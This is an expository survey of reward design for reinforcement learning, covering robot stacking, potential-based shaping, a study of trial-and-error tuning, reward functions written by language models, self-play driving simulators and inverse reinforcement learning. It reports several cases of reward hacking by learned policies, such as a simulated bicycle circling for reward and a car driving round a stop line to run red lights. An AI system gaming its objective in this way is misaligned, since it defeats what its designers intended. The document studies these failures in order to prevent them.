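| Stacking (1) | Nothing |
| Stacking, and grasping the brick (0.25) | To grasp, very slowly |
| Stacking, grasping, and reaching the brick (0.125) | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| All of these, plus amounts that grew smoothly as the arm neared the brick and then the stacking position | The whole task |

The extra rewards also caused problems. In one version, the arm gripped the brick in a way that was no use for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. The arm also learned to flip the brick over, because the researchers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. A point on the underside, for instance, rises when the brick turns upside down, even if the arm never picks it up.

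*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on a reward function but defeats its purpose. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the program is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function. Google DeepMind (2020) likewise attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the extra rewards. They started each attempt at a random point along a run by a controller that could already stack bricks. Some attempts therefore began moments before success, and the plain reward was enough. All the policies learned the task within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. A human demonstrator could supply the starting points instead of the controller. But the arm still relied on the exact positions of both bricks, which a simulator provides directly and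 a real robot may need extra instruments to find.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Adding rewards for steps that look helpful is called *reward shaping*. Its best-known failure occurred when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because on each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

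Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on shaping, reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100, so riding straight there from the first position gives a total of −3 + 100 = 97. If every move towards the goal also gets a bonus of 3, a move forwards gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so each trip forwards and back adds 1 to the total. With no discounting and no time limit, the bicycle gets the most reward by going back and forth forever and never entering the goal.

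Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give such hints without changing the best policy. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example γ is 1, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Moving forwards still earns 2, but moving back now costs 1 + 3 = 4. A trip forwards and back loses 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. Riding straight to the goal returns 106, which is 9 more than before, and every other route to the goal gains the same 9.

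The method works because the potentials cancel. Over a run through states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) + γ²(γΦ(*s*₄) − Φ(*s*₃)) + … = −Φ(*s*₁)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. Shaping therefore moves the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. (If γ is 1, the run has to end in a state with a fixed potential, usually 0.)

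*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other addition, except one that only rescales the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would collect from each state, but a designer who knew that would have little need for training. A rough estimate can still speed up learning. In one of the paper's test problems, a program crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Each attempted move succeeds about 80% of the time, so the researchers set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8.

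*Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a clothes-folding program that keeps the goal fixed in another way. The program receives a reward of 0.5 for reaching an intermediate fold and another 0.5 for finishing. With shirts, it receives the first 0.5 gradually, so a sleeve fold that closes 60% of the remaining distance adds 0.3. If the attempt fails, the program loses all the reward it has received, so the total is always 1 for success and 0 for failure.

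Safe shaping preserves the original reward, including any faults. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a thought experiment from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy is to keep cleaning up and dumping the same dirt for ever. Simple arithmetic reveals this fault without anyone having to build the robot. Basing the reward on the change in the amount of dirt on the floor would remove the fault, because dumping ten grams would then lose the robot as much reward as it had gained by collecting them.

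### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues had warned that designers who keep adjusting a reward until training works may fit it to one learning algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this concern. In its survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward.

The test task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A program scored a point for every step on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

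Booth and colleagues trained programs on 5,196 choices of those numbers and ranked the choices by how many points the programs scored. They then changed the discount factor and ranked the choices again. The rank correlation between the orders at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. One reward averaged about 94,000 points over all of training at 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

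Next they gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards described the task correctly, meaning that the policy that maximised the reward was the right one. When the food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

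One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. Each number is a reasonable judgement of how good that state is, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, which gives 0.3 a step with no risk of getting thirsty on the long walk to the food. Most participants (83%) judged states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, though every available algorithm could learn from the true score.

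Participants also discarded good rewards. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the rewards each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 people they could assess (68%), a discarded reward clearly beat the final choice under at least one algorithm. This is a lenient definition of overfitting, since a typical participant had about three discarded rewards, each compared with the final choice under three algorithms. The study also used one toy task and a one-hour limit, while engineers may work on a real robot's reward for months.

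### Written rewards for walking robots

With enough tuning, written rewards do work on real legged robots. A reward for humanoid movement often has more than 20 terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). The weights and thresholds can be very specific. In *REACH* (2026), the reward for a crawling humanoid has a weight of 3.0 on holding its body at the right height, −1.2 on bending its waist away from the crawling posture and −0.2 on the position of its wrists. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises a landing only when the force on the foot exceeds 1,100 newtons.

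Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten reward terms. Their robots earn reward for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, lifting their feet to a suitable height and staying upright. They lose reward for extreme joint positions, crossed or twisted feet, a leaning torso and jerky movements. The penalties start small and grow as the simulated robots learn to stay up longer, much as Knox and colleagues suggested for crash penalties. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics card, with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel. The researchers varied the friction, the robots' mass and the terrain, and pushed the robots at random, so that the policies would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real world. They then ran the policies on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

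*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct shaping, which lacks the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved. For walking, this may matter little, because an engineer can accept any gait that is steady and follows commands, even if another gait would be better.

For more elaborate movements, engineers can shorten the reward by having the robot imitate a recorded motion. *OmniRetarget* (2025) calls reward engineering "often the main difficulty" in humanoid reinforcement learning, but needs only five reward terms because the robot follows a clean reference motion. Its approach comes from *BeyondMimic* (2025), whose reward measures how closely each part of the body follows the reference and adds as few as three penalties. Seo and colleagues used this kind of reward to make a real G1 perform a dance more than two minutes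 long. They didn't have to define good dancing in the reward because the robot was copying recorded human motion.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do much of the tuning. In 2023, a system called Eureka used GPT-4 to write reward functions as code. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), GPT-4 writes 16 candidates at a time, and Eureka trains a policy on each in simulation. GPT-4 then revises the code using statistics on how each term of the reward behaved during training. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated tasks, including spinning a pen in a robot hand.

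A reward that works well in simulation may still fail on hardware. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a test of a reward that Eureka found for a four-legged robot without varying the simulator's physics or telling the model to consider safety. With this reward, a real Unitree Go1 had a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second. Eureka's successor, DrEureka, also has the model choose how much to vary the physics. It first works out a sensible range from how an initial policy behaves. Without that step, 15 of 16 configurations produced jerky or unsafe movement on the real robot.

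Later systems have done better. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rewards for turning an object in a robot hand with touch sensors in its fingers. On the real hand, policies trained with these rewards turned the object faster and more stably than a baseline trained with a carefully tuned human reward, and the model's reward code was about a tenth as long as the human's. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes Eurekaverse, in which the model writes increasingly difficult obstacle courses instead of rewards. Parkour policies trained on these courses transferred to a real robot and outperformed policies trained on courses designed by people.

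Walking at a commanded speed and turning an object in the hand suit this method because a simulator can measure success exactly at every step. Failure is also obvious when a robot falls or drops the object. A half-folded shirt is much harder to score, and people disagree about what a finished shirt should look like.

### Who judges the result

Eureka-style systems need a way to choose between candidate rewards, and most use a score that people wrote. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six of these systems in simulation. Five used the benchmark's score as feedback on the rewards they tried. The sixth, the Reward Design Agent, asked a model to judge from images how well the robot had completed the task.

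*RDA* (2026) introduced the Reward Design Agent and tested it on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to push a package to a target. With rewards written by people or by Eureka, the robot could succeed by kicking or throwing the package. The training statistics did not reveal the difference, so the agent was designed to use visual feedback. This feedback raised a score for following the instructions from 0.47 to 0.70, although the grader was another model, GPT-4.1.

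In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings of the robots and rated them. On tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, their ratings of whether the robot had completed the task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores. The correlation fell to 0.36 for simulated care and 0.26 for humanoids, where success depends on forces and speeds that are hard to see on video. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies scored above 75% of the standard reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores on tasks meant to reward walking or crawling. The study had only two raters, but the hopping program alone shows that the human-written score was faulty.

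Models that judge from images can also have the sensing problem. In the same study, a model scored recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people discovered the mistake only when they looked at the recordings.

Newer systems leave more of the judging to AI models. In an experiment in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built the task and its evaluator, wrote the rewards and chose between the trained policies. In ENPIRE, described in *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), people give feedback while the system builds routines for resetting the task, checking success and keeping the robot safe. After that, coding agents revise the training using trials on real robots. A laundry robot trained this way would need a routine that recognises a good fold, and *ClothDojo*'s score is still wrong roughly one time in seven.

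## How far a short written reward goes in simulated driving

The best evidence that engineers can write a usable driving reward comes from Gigaflow, a simulator that researchers at Apple built for self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used it to train a policy with a reward they call "minimalistic" and no recordings of human drivers. In 2025 the policy outscored specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, which is evidence against the view that good driving has too many attributes for anyone to weigh by hand.

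### One network for every road user

In Gigaflow, a single neural network controls up to 150 road users on the same street map. Each starts at a random place with a destination, up to three waypoints to pass on the way, and a size between a pedestrian's and a large van's. Every 0.3 seconds, the network receives each road user's speed and position, the nearby road edges and traffic lights, and the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 neighbours. It then picks one of 12 changes to the road user's forward and sideways acceleration. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase each road user's own return.

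The reward adds up the following terms:

| Term | Reward | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 at each waypoint and at the destination | fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | −weight for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded in a step | 0 to 0.1 |
| Red light | −weight for crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
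| Lane direction | penalty for facing the wrong way, tiny reward for driving parallel to the lane | up to 0.025 per second |
| Lane centre | small reward near the centre, small penalty further out | up to 0.0075 per second |
| Reversing | −weight | up to 0.0075 per second |
| Movement | small reward for driving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 per second |
| Time | tiny penalty, except when standing still | 0.000025 per second |

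Where the table gives a range, the software draws a new weight for every road user at the start of each run and includes it in that road user's inputs. The penalty for a collision may therefore be large for one car and small for its neighbour. The network has to learn to drive safely among cautious and reckless drivers without receiving their weights or destinations.

Cornelisse and colleagues describe this reward as nine individually tuned terms (they count the two lane terms as one) and cite it as an example of laborious reward engineering, but it is short compared with the roughly 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimated for the traffic law of Massachusetts or Singapore. Because the weights are random, the designers chose ranges for most of the numbers before training, and exact values only for testing.

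Much of the design work went into the simulated world rather than the reward. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason, which teaches the others to keep their distance. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds so that a car with a substantial penalty for running one would never gain by doing so. Gigaflow discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of the next goal from 1 to about 0.97, but a one-minute wait reduces it to 0.82. With four goals still ahead, a one-minute wait could reduce their total value by about 0.7, which is more than many of the randomly drawn red-light penalties. The trained policy still waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

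A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs under $8,000 at public cloud prices. During training, the cars also learn skills that the reward does not specify. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed, but after 100 billion, every car got through.

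### The benchmark scores

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

Waymax is a simulator based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Its score here comes from a formula that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised, which combines progress, collisions and departures from the road. The same policy produced all three results without retraining.

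The policy had little room to improve on two of these tests. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine resulted from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax the recorded human drives register a collision in 0.61% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow, but the human rate reflects noise in the recordings more than it reflects human driving.

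Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these tests as driving among recorded human drivers, but the other vehicles did not fully reproduce the recorded driving. They started where human drivers had been, then followed the middle of a lane in nuPlan and the recorded driver's path in Waymax. Both benchmarks set their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for following the vehicle ahead:

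acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the maximum allowed acceleration, *v* the speed, *v*₀ the desired speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the desired gap. A car at half its desired speed, with four times the desired gap, accelerates at 1 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0.875 of the maximum. A car that follows this formula is predictable and never forces its way in.

A planner can therefore score well on nuPlan without much ability to negotiate. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report a score of 92.1 for PDM, a hand-written planner. PDM generates 15 IDM-style paths, checks them for collisions and picks the best. Gigaflow scores 1.7 points higher.

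A newer system has since passed the human recordings on nuPlan. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, first trains a policy by reinforcement learning and then teaches a camera-based planner to reproduce its driving. The reward for each step of the first stage is

*h* + (1 − *d*) × (*g* + *Q*/110)

where *h* is a penalty for serious events such as a crash, *d* is 1 if such an event has just ended the run and 0 otherwise, *g* is a one-off bonus for reaching the goal, and *Q* is the product of six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance and comfort. A run lasts 110 steps, so flawless driving adds up to 1. Multiplying the scores avoids some of the trade-offs in a weighted sum. If any of the six is zero, the other five earn nothing in that step.

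The policy averaged 93.57 on three sets of nuPlan scenes and beat a replay of the human driver on all three, with a short search over possible actions added at test time. These scores come from nuPlan's formula, which has no term for red lights. The policy also trained mostly among IDM cars like those in the test, and in half of the test settings the traffic reacts to the car, while the replayed human cannot react to the traffic. Xiaomi switches to self-play for real roads because rule-driven and replayed cars don't respond as real drivers do. *DriveZero* reports that self-play makes little difference on nuPlan and attributes this to the benchmark's IDM traffic.

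Gigaflow's most quoted result comes from its own simulator, where cars with the weights set for safety averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Any collision or departure from the road counted as an incident. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favors Gigaflow because all 50 cars on each map were equally careful copies of the same policy and their sensors never missed anything. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

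### Traffic rules without a reward term

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. Their better policy, a small transformer network, scored between 17 and 29 on the CARLA routes, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. This was not a strict replication, because their networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on a map of Tartu instead of CARLA's maps, with far less driving (57 years for the transformer). The reward alone therefore can't explain the low scores, but the researchers watched recordings of the failures, and some can be traced to the reward.

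In a review of 110 cases where the transformer policy ran a red light in CARLA, about 84% arose because the Tartu reward and CARLA define the offence differently. The Tartu reward penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line legally but isn't fully inside the junction when the light changes, which the policy had no way to learn from its reward.

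The other 16% were reward hacking. In the Tartu simulator a stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so the policy steered into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalising any car that drives through the junction on red. They note that Gigaflow modelled its lights in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few red lights, and they don't know why.

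The reward had no term for stop signs because the map of Tartu does not distinguish them from the more common give-way signs, and the researchers did not want the car to stop at every sign. Of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, 62% happened when there was nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on dangerously.

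Tests on the Tartu map show that a policy can learn to turn from the correct lane and avoid other cars by trying not to crash, without learning which car should go first. The policy turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes where it had started in the wrong one. In 63 scenes where two cars were on course to collide at a junction or roundabout, they never did. However, the car on the main road gave way in 59% of these scenes, even when it had priority. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

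The policy treated pedestrians similarly, stopping for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. It stopped for 14% of those already walking across, drove behind 71% and drove in front of 15%.

More reward terms, such as a penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian, might fix some of this. But Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a computer to determine whether a car has given way at a junction. They consider adding human driving data for behaviour of this kind.

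### Unfamiliar traffic

A self-play policy learns to drive among copies of itself, and other drivers may behave differently. Distelzweig and colleagues tested this on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, selected for merging, blocked lanes and other close interactions. They tested each planner in eight kinds of traffic. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a planner scores 0 on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal.

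| Planner | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | Among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM (hand-written) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |

The self-play policy lost a third of its score when replayed human drivers replaced its copies. But PDM, which had never trained against other drivers, lost 29% in the same comparison. Both planners seem to find self-play cars easier to drive among, so the drop is weak evidence that the policy had overfitted to its copies. The self-play policy scored about twice as high as PDM in every column. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, which are mostly routine, PDM scored higher in all three kinds of traffic.

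The collision figures are more worrying. Among cars driven by the same policy, the policy caused almost no collisions at any stage of training. Among IDM cars it caused about ten times as many, and the rate showed no steady improvement over 100 billion steps. Adding comfort and lane-keeping terms to the reward widened the gap.

All of this applies to self-play with fixed reward weights. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random weights with narrowing the gap by filling the training world with different kinds of driver. They object to the amount of training this takes, and add that the designer still has to choose the ranges the weights are drawn from, and so tunes ranges instead of fixed values.

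### A crash every 400 metres

Knox and colleagues' break-even calculation finds the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked. It gives surprising results for these rewards. In the Tartu system, each waypoint adds 0.25, and a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 2 when the collision weight is at its maximum of 1. A route with the maximum of eight waypoints, five seconds apart at 10 m/s, is 400 metres long. The calculation here omits the small per-step terms because they add only about 0.2 to a smooth drive of that length.

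A completed route then returns 8 × 0.25 = 2, and a crash halfway returns 1 − 2 = −1. If a share *p* of trips succeed, the average return is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is one third. That is half a successful trip for every crash, so the break-even rate is

(0.5 + 0.5) × 400 m = one crash per 400 m

The penalty for a crash equals the reward for eight waypoints, which the car must drive 400 metres to collect.

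Gigaflow's safest weights are not much stricter. A crash at 10 m/s carries a penalty of 3 + 1 = 4, which cancels the reward from four goals. Each goal after the first is normally 20 to 200 metres from the one before, so the break-even distance is probably no more than a few kilometres, but the policy with those weights drove 3 million km between incidents.

These figures are compatible because the policy can learn to avoid collisions while losing little progress. Even a modest penalty then makes avoiding them the better choice, and a larger one changes nothing. The Tartu results fit this explanation. Cars with a very low weight on leaving the road left it more often than others, but the rate stopped falling above a weight of 0.25. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a vehicle by chance. The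 exact number therefore does not seem to matter over much of the range, which weakens the claim that a designer has to get every trade-off right.

A reward that breaks even at one crash per 400 metres is absurd as a description of what people want from a car. It works as a training signal because a driver can usually be safe and still get where they are going. When safety and progress conflict, the weights matter again. A Tartu car that waits ten seconds at a red light loses 0.025 points of movement reward. Finishing the route earns 3 points more than crashing halfway, so avoiding the wait justifies an extra crash risk of up to about 1 in 120. A commuter who met ten red lights a day and took that risk at each would crash about once every 12 days. The reward also includes a red-light penalty to prevent this, but the policy learned to get round the stop line.

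An engineer who treats the reward as a training signal also can't learn much about the car's priorities by reading it. The only way to learn them is to test the policy, and the result depends on how the other cars in the test behave.

### Half an hour of human driving

By contrast, Cornelisse and colleagues used a reward of just +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Policies trained on this reward alone hurry, again because of discounting. The discount factor is 0.99 for each tenth of a second. These policies finished their drives in 3.8 seconds on average, which makes the goal worth 0.68, while policies that also used human data took 6.4 seconds, which makes it worth 0.53. Under this reward, saving those 2.6 seconds would justify an extra crash risk of about one in ten, if the crash came halfway through the faster drive and ended it.

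Their remedy, which they call *spiced self-play*, leaves the reward alone and adds the Kullback–Leibler penalty introduced earlier, which discourages departures from a policy cloned from human driving. Training minimises

training loss = reinforcement-learning loss + *λ* × average of *D*(*τ* ‖ *π*)

*D*(*τ* ‖ *π*) = sum over actions *a* of *τ*(*a*) × log(*τ*(*a*)/*π*(*a*))

Here *τ*(*a*) is the cloned policy's probability of taking action *a*, and *π*(*a*) is the new policy's. The researchers set the multiplier *λ* to 0.075, so one hand-picked weight remains.

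Half an hour of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions to a third, but the policy left the road more often. Three hours of data gave much the same collision rate (0.6% of test scenes, against 0.7% for half an hour), and thirty hours did no better (0.8%). The share of scenes completed without incident hardly changed, from 96.7% without human data to 96.8% with half an hour and 97.3% with three hours.

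Human data changed the driving more than that suggests. Without it, 23% of the collisions the policy caused changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% with it. Serious injury becomes much more likely above that level. There were also fewer collisions, so the number of severe ones in 10,000 scenes fell from about 50 to one. With human data, the policy kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions, none of which is in the reward.

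The final policy learned to drive well through self-play rather than from the clone. The clone, trained on 30 minutes of driving, completed only 37% of the test scenes cleanly on its own, but it was good enough to show roughly what people do in a situation.

The figure of 30 minutes should not be taken too literally, because training also used data from real traffic. The training worlds came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which provided real roads, starting positions and destinations, but not the driving in between. Such data is easier to collect than good driving. When the researchers used only ten scenes, the policy caused a collision in 14% of tests even with the human penalty.

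The other reason is that the replayed vehicles in the test cannot react to the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against such replays, and these policies caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, fewer than spiced self-play. The same policies caused collisions in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes when they drove among copies of themselves. A low collision rate among replayed humans can therefore come from training against cars that never react. Spiced self-play did well without that training, which is encouraging, and it also beat plain self-play among IDM cars in a set of 200 difficult scenes (2.8% against 3.8%).

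### Which departures to penalise

*SPACeR* uses the same idea with a much larger reference, an imitation model trained on Waymo's full dataset. It also reverses the divergence to *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*), with the new policy's probabilities first, so it penalises different departures from human behaviour.

Suppose that, behind a slow lorry, the reference policy pulls out to overtake 69% of the time, stays back 30% and squeezes past on the hard shoulder 1%. One new policy almost always pulls out, while another regularly uses the hard shoulder.

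| New policy (pull out / stay back / hard shoulder) | Spiced self-play's penalty, *D*(*τ* ‖ *π*) | SPACeR's penalty, *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 35% / 15% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Spiced self-play's version gives the larger penalty to the policy that has dropped a common human habit, while SPACeR's gives it to the one that has picked up a rare habit. SPACeR's version therefore seems to suit a designer who mainly worries about strange driving. But the two systems also differ in their references, simulators and amounts of training, so their results do not show which direction works better.

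SPACeR's policy scored 0.74 on a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Plain self-play scored 0.71. The best imitation model in the comparison scored 0.77 but was about 50 times larger than SPACeR's policy and ten times slower to run. The quality of the reference model mattered surprisingly little. A policy trained with a small reference model that scored only 0.64 still reached 0.73.

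A high realism score does not guarantee good driving. *SPACeR* describes a car that lost points on the benchmark for continuing safely along a road where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. In the spiced self-play experiments, the imitation model had the highest realism score (0.755, against 0.725 for self-play with half an hour of human data) but caused more than twice as many collisions.

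SPACeR also reports that realism rose slightly when the reward for reaching the destination was removed. The written reward then consisted only of penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and the model of human driving provided the rest of the policy's guidance.

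## Inferring a reward by matching the demonstrator's features

Spiced self-play and SPACeR use human driving to correct a reward that people wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward itself from the driving. Control engineers and economists studied this problem long before roboticists did. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, called it the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every performance measure under which a given control rule is optimal. He analysed it fully for linear systems with a single control input and quadratic costs.

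Economists call their version structural estimation. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* describe John Rust's well-known study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to maintain the engine or pay a large sum to replace it. Rust used these decisions to estimate the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising.

Economists want the payoffs because they help to predict behaviour under new conditions. Roboticists give the same reason for inferring a reward instead of copying actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied so little that researchers could not predict the effect of a cut from past sales. They instead estimated car owners' preferences and calculated how owners would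 respond to other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off.

Russell (1998) brought the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. As Fischer (2012) restates it, the researcher has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of what the agent senses, along with a model of its physical surroundings. The researcher must then work out the reward function the agent is maximising. In 2000, Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for doing so.

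### When a policy is optimal under a reward

Ng and Russell began with a simple case in which the researcher knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the reward depends only on the state. Let *R* be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let *P*₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator's own action is taken in every state, and *P*ₐ the table for some other action *a*. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

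(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

where *I* is the identity matrix, γ is the discount factor, and the inequality has to hold in every state.

The condition follows from the definition of a return. Let *V* be the list of the demonstrator's expected returns from each state. Each return is the reward for the current state plus the discounted return from the next one, so *V* = *R* + γ*P*₁*V*. Solving for *V* gives (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R*. The demonstrator's action is best if it leads to states with at least as high an expected return as any other action, which means *P*₁*V* ≥ *P*ₐ*V*. The reward for the current state drops out because it is the same whatever the demonstrator does next.

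Suppose there are only two states, "behind a lorry" and "clear road", and on each step a driver can choose which one to be in next. The driver always chooses the clear road. The condition then reduces to

*R*(clear road) − *R*(behind a lorry) ≥ 0

The driving therefore shows that the clear road is at least as good as following the lorry, but not how much better. Any reward that is the same in both states also satisfies the condition, including zero everywhere, because every policy is then optimal. If the driver kept switching between the two states, the condition would hold only if the two rewards were equal.

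### Choosing one reward from many

To pick a single reward, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The demonstrator's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and the rewards should be small, with zeros in most states. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting problem as

maximise: sum over states of (smallest value of (*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* over the other actions *a*) − λ × sum over states of |*R*(*s*)|

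subject to the optimality condition and to |*R*(*s*)| ≤ *R*max in every state. The first term is the margin between the demonstrator's action and its closest rival, and the second is a penalty on large rewards. The limit *R*max is necessary because doubling every reward would otherwise double the margin. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently even when it has many variables.

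With the two road states and a limit of 1, the programme maximises

2 × (*R*(clear road) − *R*(behind a lorry)) − λ × (|*R*(clear road)| + |*R*(behind a lorry)|)

If λ is below 2, the rewards are 1 for the clear road and −1 for following the lorry. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero. The driver's behaviour determined only which state has the higher reward. The researcher determined the sizes of the rewards by choosing λ and the limit.

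Komanduru and Honorio proposed finding the smallest rewards that give a margin of at least 1 in every state, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Researchers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities from data, and a reward that fits the estimates may not make the demonstrator's policy optimal in the real world. Komanduru and Honorio proved that, for *n* states and *k* actions, their method needs on the order of *n*² log(*nk*) observations to avoid this problem, provided that some reward makes the demonstrator's actions strictly better than the alternatives. That would be far too many observations to collect for a driving problem with a million states.

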